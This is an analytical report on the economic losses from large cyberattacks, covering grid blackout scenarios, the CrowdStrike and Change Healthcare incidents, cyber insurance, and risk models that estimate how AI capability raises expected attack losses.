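The best-known study of a larger attack is Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market produced with the University of Cambridge. In this invented scenario, hackers spend months inside the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. One day in July they wreck 50 generators, which removes about a tenth of the region's capacity. The grid collapses across 15 states and Washington, DC, and 93 million people lose power. The study has three versions:

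| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost US output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

Johansmeyer considers these figures far out of line with history. The 2003 blackout cost less than $10 billion, and he doubts that twice as many victims could mean more than 24 times the loss. But the blackout in the scenario also lasts longer, and the factor of 24 comes from comparing the 2003 cost with five years of lost output. The direct losses are much closer to the historical rate:

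$60.9 billion ÷ (93 million × 3.78 days) ≈ $173

That is about $240 per person per day in today's prices, almost the same as for the 2003 blackout if people lost power for a day on average.

Johansmeyer's objection is stronger against the five-year losses. The affected area produced 32% of US output, which was about $18 trillion a year. Everything it would have produced during the average outage was worth about $60 billion:

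0.32 × $18 trillion × 3.78 ÷ 365 ≈ $60 billion

The direct losses already equal all of that, although places with backup generators would keep working and some factories could catch up later. The total would reach $243 billion only if the economy lost another three times that amount. Lloyd's assumes that exports from the area stop during the outage, consumption and labour productivity there fall by half, and market confidence falls by 5% to 20%, depending on the version. The trillion-dollar total probably depends heavily on the fall in confidence, and the 2003 blackout provides no evidence that the aftermath would be that costly.

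The length of the outage is another assumption. In the smallest version, repairing the generators takes 3.5 months on average, but half of the area has power again within three days. Parts of New York wait up to two weeks because power companies are afraid to reconnect their generators until they know what wrecked the others. If real companies reacted this way, attackers could prolong a blackout without destroying much more equipment.

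Spain's experience suggests companies might be less cautious. After the Spanish grid collapsed in April 2025, operators restored power within about a day, even though investigators took 11 months to rule out a cyberattack. But no generators had blown apart in Spain, so operators had less reason to hesitate.

### How likely the Lloyd's attack is to succeed

Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory simulated the attack using data on 244 real power plants. They varied the share of plants where the hackers could control the generators and get past the protective devices. The table shows how often hackers who chose their targets well wrecked enough capacity.

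| Share of plants hackers can compromise | Chance of success | Chance if the 20 largest plants are secure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 7% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 55% |

Lee and colleagues think a 10% share fits the Lloyd's scenario best. If AI raised the share to 20%, the attack would be more than eight times as likely to succeed. Securing just 20 plants would cancel that increase.

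The simulation leaves out the risk that someone notices the hackers. It also uses Lloyd's assumption that losing 18,000 MW would black out the region, so the percentages are the chances of wrecking the generators, not of causing the blackout. It treats each plant as a separate problem for the hackers, but if most plants had the same equipment set up the same way, one method could work almost everywhere.

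Lloyd's calls its scenario improbable but places it within the one-in-200-year risks that insurers must be able to survive. If an attempt has a 7% chance of success, a success every 200 years implies an attempt about every 14 years:

0.07 × 200 = 14

Nobody has publicly reported even one attempt on that scale.

### Could hackers use batteries to bring down a grid?

Grid operators pay owners of large batteries to steady the grid's frequency by charging or discharging quickly. Hackers who controlled enough batteries could destabilize it instead. Centrii's *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack* (2026) presents a model called Gridlock, in which hackers take over 1,500 battery units in Texas, or 5.4% of the fleet. In the model, up to 30 million people lose power, at a cost of $12 billion to $65 billion. Centrii sells security software to energy companies, so it has a commercial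 interest in the result.

Gridlock assumes that Texas has about 28,000 MW of batteries. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, gave a figure of 15,712 MW for February in a presentation to its board, *Understanding Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026). Developers planned to add 12,900 MW during 2026, so Gridlock's figure is reasonable for the end of the year if they build everything on time.

The number of batteries the hackers need is harder to defend. The 1,500 units in Texas add up to about 1,500 MW, but in the model, blacking out Britain takes about 1,900 MW, even though its grid is smaller. Help Net Security also points out that Centrii doesn't reconcile the 1,500 units with its other estimate, that 11 to 21 units of 2 MW each could destabilise a regional grid.

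The top of the cost range looks too high as well. At $250 per person per day, a loss of $65 billion means that 30 million people spend almost nine days without power:

$65 billion ÷ (30 million × $250) ≈ 8.7 days

Yet Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, says the attack wouldn't damage the batteries, and operators can usually restore power much faster when equipment is intact. The bottom of the range implies a blackout of a day and a half, which is more plausible. The model's cost estimate for a national blackout in Britain is £2 billion to £10 billion, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). That is £30 to £150 per person, about a tenth of the loss per Texan.

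The 92% in Centrii's headline is the chance of at least one attack by 2031 that affects a million people or more, not the chance of losing the whole Texas grid. It implies a yearly chance of about 40%, although no attack like this has ever happened. Centrii had to assume how often break-ins succeed and that attackers become 15% more capable each year, so its estimate could be wrong even though it ran 10,000 simulations.

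Gridlock does point to a real weakness. Companies called aggregators can each control hundreds or thousands of solar panels and batteries (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025), so breaking into one aggregator could replace many separate attacks. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that spreading these devices over many sites makes a grid more resilient, because attackers have to disrupt far more targets. But that resilience may depend more on how many independent companies control the devices than on how many devices there are.

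### Why coordination is the main obstacle

Van der Merwe examined two ways attackers could cause a $100 billion blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering cascading failures and keeping the grid from recovering. The main limit on attackers seems to be the capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. He found no single technical step that holds them back. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise expects an attack to need months of planning and an organisation that can coordinate a broadly skilled team. But it thinks security measures would be unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker.

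Long preparation gives defenders time to find the intruders. Suppose hackers must stay hidden in 50 plants for six months, and at each plant defenders have a 1% chance of finding them each month. The hackers would probably fail to keep all 50 intrusions secret:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If AI cut the wait to one month, their chance would be much better:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* similarly warns that AI could take away defenders' time to react. But faster AI tools can be easier to detect, which would raise the 1%. And finding one intruder protects the other plants only if companies warn each other. In the Lloyd's scenario, some companies notice strange traffic but don't share what they found.

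Van der Merwe thinks the strongest states may already be capable of a $100 billion attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear whether better AI would make them more dangerous in this respect. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading state-level team cuts off about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses, but tries to stay below the level that would make retaliation certain. Deterrence is less effective against mistakes, and experts consulted for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

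Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that let less skilled attackers black out 100 million people would probably pose worse dangers in other areas, so a company that waited for this ability before acting would probably act too late.

He thinks a $10 billion attack would be a more useful threshold because it looks qualitatively easier. The 2003 blackout supports his view, since it cost about $12 billion in today's prices without any attack. To cause a similar loss, hackers would need to start a cascade, but they might not have to destroy equipment or stop engineers from restoring power. The attack would still be much larger than past ones. At $143 per person per day, a $10 billion loss means 10 million people losing power for a week, which is over 1,000 times the disruption in Ukraine.

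### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI could coordinate attacks on many targets at once and let individuals cause disruption that once required a government. The first prediction is easy to believe, since many copies of an agent could each study a different power plant. The simulation by Lee and colleagues suggests that the agents could fail at most plants and still wreck enough generators to cause a large blackout.

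The evidence so far shows AI helping attackers reach many easy targets. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. But the attacker relied on stolen passwords and on devices that lacked a second login check. Attackers targeting a grid would face many kinds of equipment and better defences, and would have to keep all their access until they were ready to use it.

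Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents 50 simulated power companies to attack instead of one. The companies would need different equipment and human defenders, and the agents would have to stay hidden and then act at a set time. If agents did nearly as well against 50 companies as against one, coordination would no longer be much of an obstacle. If one mistake regularly exposed the whole operation, van der Merwe's argument would look stronger.

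Real intrusions could provide evidence too. Chinese state hackers have already kept access to American utilities for years, so another state doing the same would reveal little about AI. Finding that a group of ten people had secret access to the control systems of dozens of unrelated power companies would be much more worrying.

Power companies' own use of AI could also increase the risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that putting AI into more critical systems could make them easier to attack and harder to restore, because AI itself is vulnerable to attack. A power company that replaced its control room staff with AI agents might save money but have nobody left who could run the grid by hand.

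## Could the failure of one shared service spread through the economy?

Two incidents in 2024 showed that a single failure can spread through much of an economy. A faulty software update cost perhaps $15 billion worldwide, and an attack on one American payments company strained the finances of most US hospitals. Losses in insurers' scenarios for larger failures range from under $1 billion to trillions of dollars. The cryptography that protects the internet is even more widely shared, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI had helped find weaknesses in it. Nobody has reported an attack that uses them.

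### How one failure reaches thousands of organisations

Hackers who want to black out a country have to get into dozens of power companies. Attacking a service that many companies share could save them much of that work. A cloud provider runs other companies' software on its own machines, so breaking into the provider can stop customers the hackers never attacked directly. The maker of a popular program sends the same update to every user, so hackers who tamper with the update can reach many users at once. If a payment network fails, shops that depend on it can't take cards, even if they don't know they use it.

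Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* calls the danger of such systemic events accumulation risk. How far the losses spread depends mainly on how long the outage lasts and whether substitutes are available. A shop whose card terminal fails for an hour loses little, because customers pay cash or come back later. If the terminal fails for two weeks, the shop may be unable to pay its suppliers, which spreads the losses to them.

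AI could help attackers find flaws in widely used programs, but big technology companies can afford better defences than a small water utility.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty configuration file that crashed their computers. The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, report that the file affected 8.5 million devices. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

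Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, but they included computers at a quarter of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that health care companies in the group directly lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and six airlines about $860 million, but manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost only $36 million.

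Parametrix sells insurance against outages and published its estimate five days after this outage, so its figures are rough. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million. If Delta's figure and Parametrix's estimate are both right, the other five airlines lost an average of $72 million each, which is possible because Delta had unusual trouble recovering. Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters that the worldwide loss could reach $15 billion, Neowin reports.

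$15 billion ÷ 8.5 million devices ≈ $1,800 per device

That is about a tenth of the estimated cost per computer for NotPetya. The faulty file left data intact, which made recovery much faster. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97% of the affected software was running again by 24 July. The share reached about 99% on 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

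A malicious update could have wiped the same computers. The Lloyd's worm scenario implies a cost of about $2,600 per computer, and the NotPetya estimate about $17,000:

8.5 million × $2,600 ≈ $22 billion

8.5 million × $17,000 ≈ $145 billion

The higher figure is probably too high, because damage grows more slowly than the number of computers hit. The attackers would also have to take over a security company's update system without anyone noticing. Russia did something similar to smaller software makers in NotPetya and SolarWinds, so such a takeover is not far-fetched.

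### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes bills and payments between American hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access system that had no second login check. Nine days later they encrypted the company's files, and its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change Healthcare's systems to contain the attack.

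Doctors could still treat patients, but many couldn't bill for it, and pharmacies struggled to check what insurers would pay. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. Most pharmacy claims were going through again within weeks, but the company took until late in the year to restore some other services.

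UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and put its costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, or 140 times the ransom. It also lent health care providers about $9 billion, which gives an idea of how much cash they were missing, though most of that is not a loss because providers have to repay it. The $3.1 billion leaves out what providers spent on extra staff and borrowing, and nobody has a reliable total for the whole health system.

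The criminals also took data on about 190 million people, some of which could help fraudsters for years.

Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, which was short but affected many industries, this one affected a single industry and lasted much longer, partly because customers needed time to connect their billing software to a competitor. How quickly customers can switch is therefore at least as important as how many there are.

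### What insurers' scenarios assume

In 2017, Lloyd's and the cyber-risk company Cyence published a scenario in which activists slip malicious code into cloud providers' systems and customers lose service for two or three days. Security Magazine's *Global Cyberattack Could Cost $121 Billion* (2017) gives an average loss of $53 billion, with a range from $15 billion to $121 billion. The magazine calls this the most likely scenario, but the $53 billion comes from simulations of extreme losses. A milder version had an average loss of $4.6 billion.

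For many customers, the CrowdStrike outage lasted about as long, and it cost about as much as the bottom of that range. A worse outage could therefore plausibly cost tens of billions of dollars.

A later Lloyd's scenario is much harder to check. In 2023 it estimated that an attack on a major payment system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. As in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, the figure measures how far economic output falls below what economists would otherwise expect. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so the central estimate is a fall of about 0.7%:

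$3.5 trillion ÷ (5 × $100 trillion) = 0.7%

A 0.7% fall would have to last five years to produce the estimated loss. Most failed payments can go through a few days later, so a loss this large requires a very long outage or lasting damage to trade and confidence. No past cyberattack has had such an effect. The estimated loss is over 200 times the worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage.

Eling, with Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, used one method for six scenarios so that the results would be comparable. They treat the economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. An attack stops part of one industry's output, the model calculates how much its customers lose, and each industry then recovers at an assumed speed.

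| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion |
| Failure of a cloud provider | $0.54–1.26 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Attack on city governments' systems | $23.3 billion |
| Attack on major internet networks | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on several industries at once | $24.2–47.1 billion |

A simplified version, for one industry that recovers steadily, shows why the assumptions matter so much:

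loss = daily output × share stopped × days to recover ÷ 2

Suppose an industry produces $10 billion a day and an attack stops half of it. If output recovers steadily, the total loss is $10 billion when full recovery takes 4 days and $100 billion when it takes 40.

Eling attributes the tenfold range for hospitals to uncertainty about the speed of recovery. But the scenario assumes that hospitals recover in two to three weeks, only a 1.5-fold difference, so most of the range presumably comes from different assumptions about how much work stops at the start. The highest estimate for hospitals also exceeds the highest estimate for an attack on several industries at once, so the ranking of the scenarios reflects their inputs more than the relative danger of the attacks.

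Eling's cloud estimate looks too low. The CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies more than four times its upper figure. The comparison is imperfect, because Parametrix found that cloud systems recovered faster than physical computers and warned insurers not to model cloud failures on this outage alone. Still, Lloyd's average is at least 42 times as high as Eling's estimates. Lloyd's also counts losses outside the United States, but that can't explain most of the gap.

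### AI-found weaknesses in shared cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves where they came from, so a computer can check whether an update is really from the software's maker. It protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi and parts of the electricity grid (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Most of these systems rely on the same few algorithms. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every product that uses it, even if the product was programmed correctly, whereas a programming mistake affects one company's product.

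On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that the weaknesses have always existed and "aren’t an immediate threat to the public". The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

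On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's NCSC, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe any British check of the mathematics.

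Another American statement, from the standards agency NIST (2026), is easy to misread as reassurance about the same discovery. NIST said it had assessed research by Anthropic and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the research seems to be a paper on those newer standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

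Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects there is a way to use ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use widely. A source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one of these curves was "broken", but cryptographers also use that word when an attack is impractical. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened the algorithms it tells operators to remove.

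Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and called it "the domain of national security". If that is right, espionage is the most immediate danger. The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and switching to new algorithms can't protect copies they already have.

Forged signatures would be more useful for a destructive attack, because they could make a malicious update look genuine. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses allow this. The NSA says the signature checks built into some devices are hard to change, so owners may have to replace the hardware.

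Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, which limits what spies can collect from now on. Soghoian worries that moving the rest too fast could take important systems offline. Much like CrowdStrike's outage, that would be an accident caused by an attempt to improve security.

### What insurance markets can reveal

Insurers lose money if they underestimate disasters, so their prices should contain some information about rare ones. However, they pay for only a small part of the damage. Fortune (2024) reports two estimates of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage, $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion, which together span 2% to 10% of the total damage if that was $15 billion. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of losses. Many companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and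 their policies often had low limits.

CyberCube, which made the second estimate, said the outage "does not come close" to the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital. Insurers therefore take much larger events seriously, but they need capital only for losses they have promised to cover.

Insurers have narrowed their cyber coverage since NotPetya. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the next year. Lloyd's told its insurers that their stand-alone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude losses from failures of the electricity supply or the internet.

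A disaster that an insurance policy excludes adds nothing to the policy's price, however likely the disaster is. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a state-backed attack that does $100 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that excludes the attack can charge the same premium it would charge if the chance were zero.

An insurer's refusal to cover an event also doesn't show how likely the event is. Insurers can cover house fires because only a few customers have one in any year. If a cloud provider failed, thousands of customers could file claims on the same day, so an insurer might refuse to cover that risk even if it thought a failure was very unlikely.

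Claims of $62 billion, the largest loss in the six scenarios, would use up about four years of cyber insurance premiums, which total roughly $15 billion a year worldwide. Eling considers the scenarios insurable because that loss is well below the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina, but property insurers, who paid for much of Katrina, collect far more in premiums than cyber insurers do.

Catastrophe bonds put a more direct price on rare events. Investors lend money and lose some or all of it if an insurer's claims from a disaster exceed an agreed amount. The first cyber bonds sold to a wide group of investors, in late 2023, paid roughly 9% to 13% a year above a safe interest rate. Suppose the safe rate is 5%, a bond pays 15%, and a disaster would wipe out the whole investment. An investor who cared only about the average result would break even if the yearly chance of disaster was about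 9%:

0.91 × $115 ≈ $105

The models behind these bonds gave much lower expected losses, of a few per cent a year at most. Investors may have distrusted the models or wanted extra pay for an unfamiliar risk, and we can't tell which from the price. Each of those first bonds raised no more than $150 million, so they provide little evidence about a loss of $100 billion. A bond pays out on the insurer's own claims, so an attack that the insurer's policies exclude could cause enormous damage without costing the investors anything.

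## How do risk models turn AI test scores into expected losses?

Risk models estimate how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Multiplying these four numbers gives an expected annual loss. In the most detailed attempt so far, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss for seven of nine kinds of attack. But in the one case where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, their answers could differ by a factor of more than ten. The models are therefore more useful for showing where AI might matter than for predicting losses.

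### Why a test score isn't enough

AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model crosses certain thresholds, but they define the thresholds differently, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber threshold in February 2026.

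*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims to make it possible to state with 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. It cites aviation, where US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators can check that number against a long record of flights. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the method, had not yet checked its cyber models against real incidents when it presented the results.

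### One scenario from score to loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoices to a state that steals missile designs. Its five levels of attacker correspond to TA1 to TA5. In one scenario, ten TA3 groups, each with about ten people, attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups break in through a flaw in a public website or device, copy data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

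Without AI, each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attack has nine steps that can fail, and multiplying their chances of success gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance of succeeding. A successful attack costs the victim an average of $650,000 in recovery. The victim also has a 30% chance of paying a $550,000 ransom, which brings the expected loss to about $0.8 million per successful attack.

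10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of 200 attempts is largely a guess, because the researchers found no usable data on failed attacks. They chose it after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. Using 400 would double the estimated loss. The ransom estimates are plausible. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person as these groups, criminals would collect about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million they collected in 2024.

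The next step is to turn test scores into something experts can judge. The researchers used two tests: Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real flaws that companies paid outsiders to report. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty. The best AI system at the time had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert this into a single level of ability, they added up the ranks and found how many of the easiest tasks would give a similar sum:

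3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. Real AI systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached then estimated what attackers could do with an AI that solved every task up to a given level. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their answers and estimated again. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because joining a ransomware network takes money and reputation as well as skill. One network, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download.

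This took eight weeks for a single scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with these most likely values:

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
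| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
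| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

Nobody re-estimated the other four steps, because attackers already succeed at each of them at least 85% of the time. With those unchanged, the overall chance of success rises from 6.4% to 10.3% with the AI of late 2025, and to 13.2% with an AI that solves every task. Simple multiplication then gives:

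12 × 215 × 0.103 × $0.92 million ≈ $240 million

18 × 250 × 0.132 × $0.95 million ≈ $560 million

The published totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses the experts' ranges as well as their most likely values. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this 100,000 times. With the AI of late 2025, the most common result is about $103 million, and 90% of results fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. The $103 million isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the first is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

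The human experts expected much larger increases. The simulated estimates of probabilities were close to theirs, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight scenarios may understate AI's effect. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Where the models show the most uplift

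With the AI of late 2025, the biggest relative increase was in phishing by TA1 amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and research their recipients. Yet neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures persuasion. The ransomware model has a similar problem, since it uses Cybench's cryptography puzzles to predict how well criminals would negotiate a ransom.

In the risk models, AI doesn't consistently help amateur attackers more than expert attackers, or the reverse. In the scenario where attackers target a large power company, the simulated experts thought the AI of late 2025 would help little with sophisticated exploits. They expected an AI that solved every test task to help with real exploits, which AI models released in 2026 can already write.

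None of the four main factors dominates across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker is never the most important. AI tends to help attackers most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated answers suggest that unreliable AI tools could get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall comes from how the model calculates averages. For quantities such as costs, it uses this formula:

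average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some cost is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million, with an average of about $15 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to $5–15 million, the average falls to $10 million. The expected loss drops by a third even though AI has changed nothing. The simulated experts often narrowed the range this way, so the result is weak evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful. The campaigns that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 suggest the opposite.

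### Starting from the cybercrime total

Anterola and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with the estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and dividing it among ten kinds of attack. Their main calculation assumes that AI increases the number of attacks, raises the chance of success for the three lowest levels of attacker, and gives defenders no benefit. The researchers also chose how to divide the harm between attackers and assigned most of it to less skilled ones, so the model isn't independent evidence that those attackers matter most.

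For a model as capable as Claude Mythos, Anterola and colleagues calculate that a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion:

$1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ $67 billion

The $67 billion estimate depends on the total cost of cybercrime. It would be about $13 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and $133 billion if it costs $1 trillion. All three estimates are far above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but they depend on the same guesses about how much AI helps attackers. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is awkward because the law's threshold applies to a single incident. Millions of small frauds could add $67 billion in losses without any one of them coming close to $1 billion.

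A model would cross the proposed safety threshold by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, so the threshold doesn't depend on these dollar figures. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 6 of 10. No model from before 2026 had completed it.

To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A dangerous model could also escape notice. If it succeeded 5% of the time, it would probably fail all ten runs:

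0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Requiring a minimum success rate above zero would fix the first problem, but Anterola and colleagues avoid this because any particular rate would be easier to dispute. Requiring more runs would help with the second problem.

### A phishing model that can learn from new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such models as Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also uses. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. New evidence about one event changes the estimates for the others.

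To estimate AI's effect on phishing, for example, researchers can separately consider how it affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the automation of attacks and the number of messages, as well as how it helps people detect phishing. They can then look for data on each part instead of guessing at the total effect.

A tiny invented network shows how updating works. Suppose AI writes 30% of phishing emails, and employees click on 4% of those but only 2% of the rest. If an employee clicks on a phishing email, the chance that AI wrote it is:

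(0.30 × 0.04) ÷ (0.30 × 0.04 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 46%

The click raises the probability from 30% to 46%. A larger network could link clicks to stolen passwords and then to financial losses, so better data on clicks would also change the estimated loss.

Jackson and colleagues consider AI's help to defenders, which the other two models leave out. But they don't propose a specific threshold. A network also can't produce reliable results from poor probabilities.

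### Can a model keep up with attackers and defenders?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, criticised SaferAI's approach in an online exchange with its developers. One of his objections was that the factors affect one another. More criminals will try attacks if they become more profitable, but if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and attackers may already have hit the easiest targets.

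Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. Losses double if nothing else changes, and triple if the extra profit also attracts 50% more attackers. They return to their old level if defenders respond by halving the chance of success. A model that treats these factors as independent gives the same estimate for all three cases. The modellers acknowledged this limitation. They could link the factors statistically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link, which could add as much error as it removed.

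Tests also stop being informative once AI can solve nearly all their tasks. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because the best score had reached about 93%. SaferAI's model would treat two systems that solved every task as equally dangerous, even if only one could break into a real company. Roger doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about Mythos's likely impact. The modellers accepted that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. They said they were adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and records of real incidents.

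Their deeper disagreement was about what to ask experts. Roger guessed that experts who knew what a model could do would predict its yearly damage better if asked for the figure directly, because they could allow for new kinds of attack, government intervention and better defences, even if they couldn't put each into a formula. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favoured breaking a problem into parts. They also worried that experts answering a broad question might each imagine a different scenario, and that a single total wouldn't show which step of an attack the risk came from.

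Roger was unconvinced by the argument that experts agree more on narrow questions. If they agree on every part but still disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The model then combines the parts the way the organisers chose, which hides the disagreement.

Roger is probably right that these models leave out too much to give a reliable total. But direct estimates can be poor too. In the survey on worms, experts' direct estimates of yearly losses were several times higher than the losses implied by their own probability estimates. Asking for both exposes such contradictions, and the modellers said they would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed model.

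SaferAI's model has other gaps, whichever method researchers use to combine the experts' answers. It assumes that attackers can use AI without safeguards, so its results describe a worst case for attackers' access to AI. It also handles tail risk badly, because the experts estimated average damage and a range around it, not the chance of a rare disaster.

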